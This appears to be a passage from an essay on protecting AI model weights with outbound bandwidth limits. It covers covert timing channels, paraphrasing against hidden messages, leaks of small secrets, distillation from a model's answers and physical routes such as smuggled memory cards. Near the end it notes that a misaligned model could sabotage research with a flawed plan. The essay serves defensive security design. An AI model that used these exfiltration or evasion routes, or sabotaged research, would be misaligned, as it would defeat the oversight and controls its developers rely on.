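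A separate device is harder to attack if its job is simple. Suppose it accepts only forms of exactly 40 bytes, and no more than 65,000 of them a day, one for each experiment. An intruder who filled every form with stolen data could send only 2.6 MB a day and would need more than 1,000 years to copy 1 TB. The device only has to measure and count the forms, not detect whether they contain stolen data, so in effect it is another rate limit.

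Moving a summariser to the boundary doesn't turn it into a hard limit, because the device there becomes less trustworthy as it does more. Summarising requires a language model, which runs on a large amount of software. The model would also process text from machines that the intruder controls, and he could write that text to manipulate the model.

Greenblatt considered having a program paraphrase the model's answers, which might destroy messages hidden in the wording. He wasn't sure how much this would add, because the program would have to be secure and its workings kept secret from the attacker. But he noted that known ways of hiding a message so that it survives paraphrasing can carry very little data. Paraphrasing might therefore slow a theft that hides data in real answers, but it wouldn't slow an intruder who could bypass the program.

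The hardware limit still misses side channels such as the timing of messages. Greenblatt thinks designers could keep them negligible, but he warns that this might require the computers that operate the cable to remain secure. Counting the data requires only one uncompromised counter. To prevent leaks through timing, a separate device could send packets of equal size at fixed intervals, using blank packets when there is no data to send, so that the machines inside could no longer control when a message leaves.

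### Replies to incoming data

Incoming data doesn't count towards the limit, but the replies to it do. An ordinary internet connection sends an acknowledgement for roughly every two packets it receives. If each packet is 1,500 bytes and each acknowledgement is 40 bytes, incoming data at 75 Mbit/s would fill a 1 Mbit/s outbound link with acknowledgements alone. The machine inside can also send a signal by varying the timing of the acknowledgements.

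A company could bring in training text through an inward-pointing diode, which allows no replies. Smith points out that this rules out protocols such as TCP, the usual method of sending data over the internet, because TCP begins with a two-way exchange. Without replies, the sender can't tell whether the data arrived. A company might accept that for training text, which it can check and send again, but it would be awkward for an agent waiting for confirmation that its results arrived.

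Moskowitz and Kang describe a compromise they call the pump, which sits between the two networks. It stores each incoming message and acknowledges it, then passes the message to the protected side and keeps a copy until that side confirms receipt. The pump bases the delay before each acknowledgement on the protected side's recent average response time and adds some randomness. The sender gets confirmation that its message is safe, while a hostile program on the protected side can only weakly influence the timing.

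Other ways of suppressing hidden signals burden honest users more. In one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, a database makes a change only if every user involved agrees, so one user can signal to another by refusing. The designers can obscure the signal by adding random refusals. With 15 users, if each randomly refuses 10% of the time, an honest change takes almost five attempts on average, and at 20% it takes 28. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels entirely.

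### Small secrets

A limit that holds back terabytes for months is useless for a secret that fits in an email. A 10 kB research note crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in 0.08 seconds. Even at 0.07 Mbit/s, the strictest limit calculated so far for the running example, it takes about a second:

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 0.07 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
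| Experiment plan of 2,000 tokens | 8 kB | 0.06 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Research note | 10 kB | 0.08 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Training program of 500 lines | 20 kB | 0.16 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Large collection of research code (assumed size) | 50 MB | 6.7 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Model weights, uncompressed | 1 TB | 93 days | 3.6 years |

To make the research note take 180 days to send out, the company would have to cut the link to about one bit every three minutes, which is too slow for any useful work to get through.

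The older government guidance makes the same point with satellite photographs and encryption keys. In the first example, a system holds 10,000 images of about 2 million bits each and has a covert channel that carries 10,000 bits a second. A spy needs about three and a half minutes per image and can steal less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which the guidance treats as negligible. In the second example, a system creates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second could leak one of those keys in under 11 minutes. For this system, the guidance suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, one five-millionth of the rate it accepts for the photographs.

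Guidance from that period generally treated channels above 100 bits a second as fast and those below 1 bit a second as usually acceptable. The 1 Mbit/s limit is 10,000 times the 100-bit figure. It makes sense only because the weights are so large, and a company shouldn't assume that it protects anything else.

A low average rate can also hide a brief leak. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time and whose later bits each take twice as long as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet a four-bit message gets through intact in 15 units. They propose a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message the designers can tolerate leaking, in how much time and with how much accuracy. A company with an enclave would tolerate losing a large fraction of the weights but no part of a key.

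#### Keys

A key must be kept from leaving at any speed. The SL5 draft's approach, a secure element that the host computer cannot read, is suitable because the accelerator can use the key without revealing it to other machines. A leak of some keys could also defeat the outbound limit. A thief who copies an encrypted drive on its way between two enclaves has a terabyte or more that he can't read, but the key that unlocks it can cross the link in about a quarter of a millisecond. The keys to these drives therefore have to stay off any machine that can send data out.

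#### Algorithmic ideas

An idea for a better training method may be very valuable to a rival and fit on a single page. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research and software among the assets they want to protect, but they write the bandwidth rule in SC-7(10) specifically for models. The rule could hardly protect research ideas anyway, because most researchers work in the research network, where their ideas are already outside the enclave.

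Keeping the research network disconnected from the outside protects those ideas much better, but insiders can still take them. Smith cites Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave documents to WikiLeaks, as proof that insiders can defeat even the best rules that depend on people following them. A researcher can also remember an idea and leave with it. Thiergart and colleagues vary their building requirements according to whether a company wants to prevent the theft of algorithms as well as weights, so they leave some of this decision to the company.

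#### Experiment plans

Sending out plans instead of full implementations greatly reduces the data that leaves the enclave, but it may not reduce the number of secrets that leave. A plan contains the idea, the comparison that would test it and the expected result. If the company starts 65,000 experiments a day with plans of 8 kB each, the plans total 520 MB a day. A spy in the research network could learn the company's research direction from those files, without searching through the 518 GB that the agents write each day. Sending only plans protects the weights well, but it does little to protect the research unless the company also restricts who can read the plans.

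Filtering protects small secrets from the people or programs that read the enclave's output, as long as the enclave is working as intended. If the output form has no field for the training method, an uncompromised filter won't send the method out. Human reviewers can catch some of what the form misses, but neither the form nor the reviewers help once an intruder has taken over the filter or can hide the secret in a permitted field.

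### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can distill a model using only its answers, without breaking into the enclave. The weights stay inside, and inference verification would pass every answer because each one is genuine.

The rival needs far less data than the weights contain, although the exact amount depends on the skill being copied. Suppose he wants a million examples, each with 2,700 tokens of reasoning and 300 tokens of answer. The full set takes up 12 GB, which a 1 Mbit/s link can send in about 27 hours. Without the reasoning, the set takes up 1.2 GB and can be sent in under three hours. The outbound limit does little to prevent distillation either way. If withholding the reasoning helps, it does so by giving the rival less to learn from.

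A rival who gets the full trace can train a model on the steps used to solve a problem. With only the answer, the model has to work out the steps itself. The rival can still have it attempt each problem many times and train it on the attempts that reach the same answer, but this takes more computing and works badly on problems the model almost never solves. A summary is more useful to the rival than the answer alone and less useful than the full trace, though a good one may reveal the step that made the problem difficult.

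Agents reveal more, because much of their skill is visible in what they do. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of two open models, messages and tool calls, rather than reasoning, made up between 32% and 71% of the output. A rival who records those calls can see which file the agent opened, what it changed and how it recovered from a failed test, so removing the reasoning still leaves a fairly complete demonstration. Sending only plans would hide the protected model's own coding but would teach the rival how it designs experiments.

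Sun and colleagues say developers hide reasoning partly because they fear distillation. This shows that developers may expect hiding it to help, but not how well it works. The title *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* suggests that hidden reasoning doesn't always stay hidden. Fabien Roger's experiment for Greenblatt's post measured how well a small model predicted a larger one's words, not whether the small model could do the same tasks. A direct test would be to train identical models separately on full traces, summaries and bare answers, then compare what each could do. I expect withholding the reasoning to make distillation slower and more expensive, but I wouldn't rely on it to keep a valuable ability secret.

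Greenblatt's compression scheme has a related problem, because a company that trains the weak model outside the enclave to imitate the protected one is itself distilling the protected model. As the imitation improves, the company can use a slower link, but the copy outside may become more worth stealing. The company would have to keep testing both what the weak model can do and how well it compresses text.

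An intruder in the data centre could also use the company's own accelerators to distil the protected model into a smaller one. A model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10 GB and could leave over a 1 Mbit/s link in 22 hours. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts this would be practical, because the training would need many accelerators for a long time and somebody would probably notice. The intruder could instead steal the company's training code, which is much smaller, and train a model elsewhere. Distilling inside the data centre would mainly save the intruder computing power, which would matter more if accelerators became very scarce.

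For the air-gapped research network in the SL5 draft, the main protection against distillation is that outsiders never receive the model's answers. To distill the model, a spy would first have to get many answers out of the network. A public service sells its answers, so it has to rely on noticing customers who appear to be collecting training data.

### Thefts that avoid the link

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. Somebody who copied 1 TB of weights onto one and carried it out in ten minutes would move data at 13 Gbit/s, about 13,000 times the limit on the cable.

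Greenblatt proposes a building with a single guarded entrance, thick concrete walls and a metal shield that blocks radio signals. He admits that the guards' scanners might miss a storage device made without metal. He also considers attackers who drill through a wall, or who hide a small robot in the building during construction so that it can drill its way out later. He hopes to force attackers to attempt schemes that sound this far-fetched. A thief at the building risks arrest, whereas a remote intruder who fails can try again from another country.

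Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and a ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones in secure areas. They also want accelerators to detect physical tampering and, where appropriate, erase sensitive data. The racks are shielded partly because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that someone nearby may be able to read, and a counter on the outgoing cable wouldn't detect those signals.

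An intruder may only need to use the model inside the enclave, without taking the weights, for example to look for security flaws in another organisation's software. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry 31,250 tokens a second as plain text, enough for everything that 625 agents write. If he wants only the finished attack, he needs almost none of that capacity. Reducing the company's legitimate output doesn't stop him, and a limit strict enough to stop him would also stop the company's own work.

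Greenblatt considers an intruder's use of the model on the company's systems much less harmful than losing the weights, though still capable of causing huge problems. The company can end such use by finding the intruder and shutting him out, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can keep using the model for as long as he has the hardware to run it. Greenblatt also thinks the company might be able to make it hard for an intruder to go undetected for long.

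An intruder could also sabotage the company's research without sending anything out, by corrupting a training run or falsifying results. A misaligned model could sabotage research through its ordinary work, for example by writing a flawed plan. The plan would fit easily within the outbound limit, and the weaker model outside might carry it out exactly as written.
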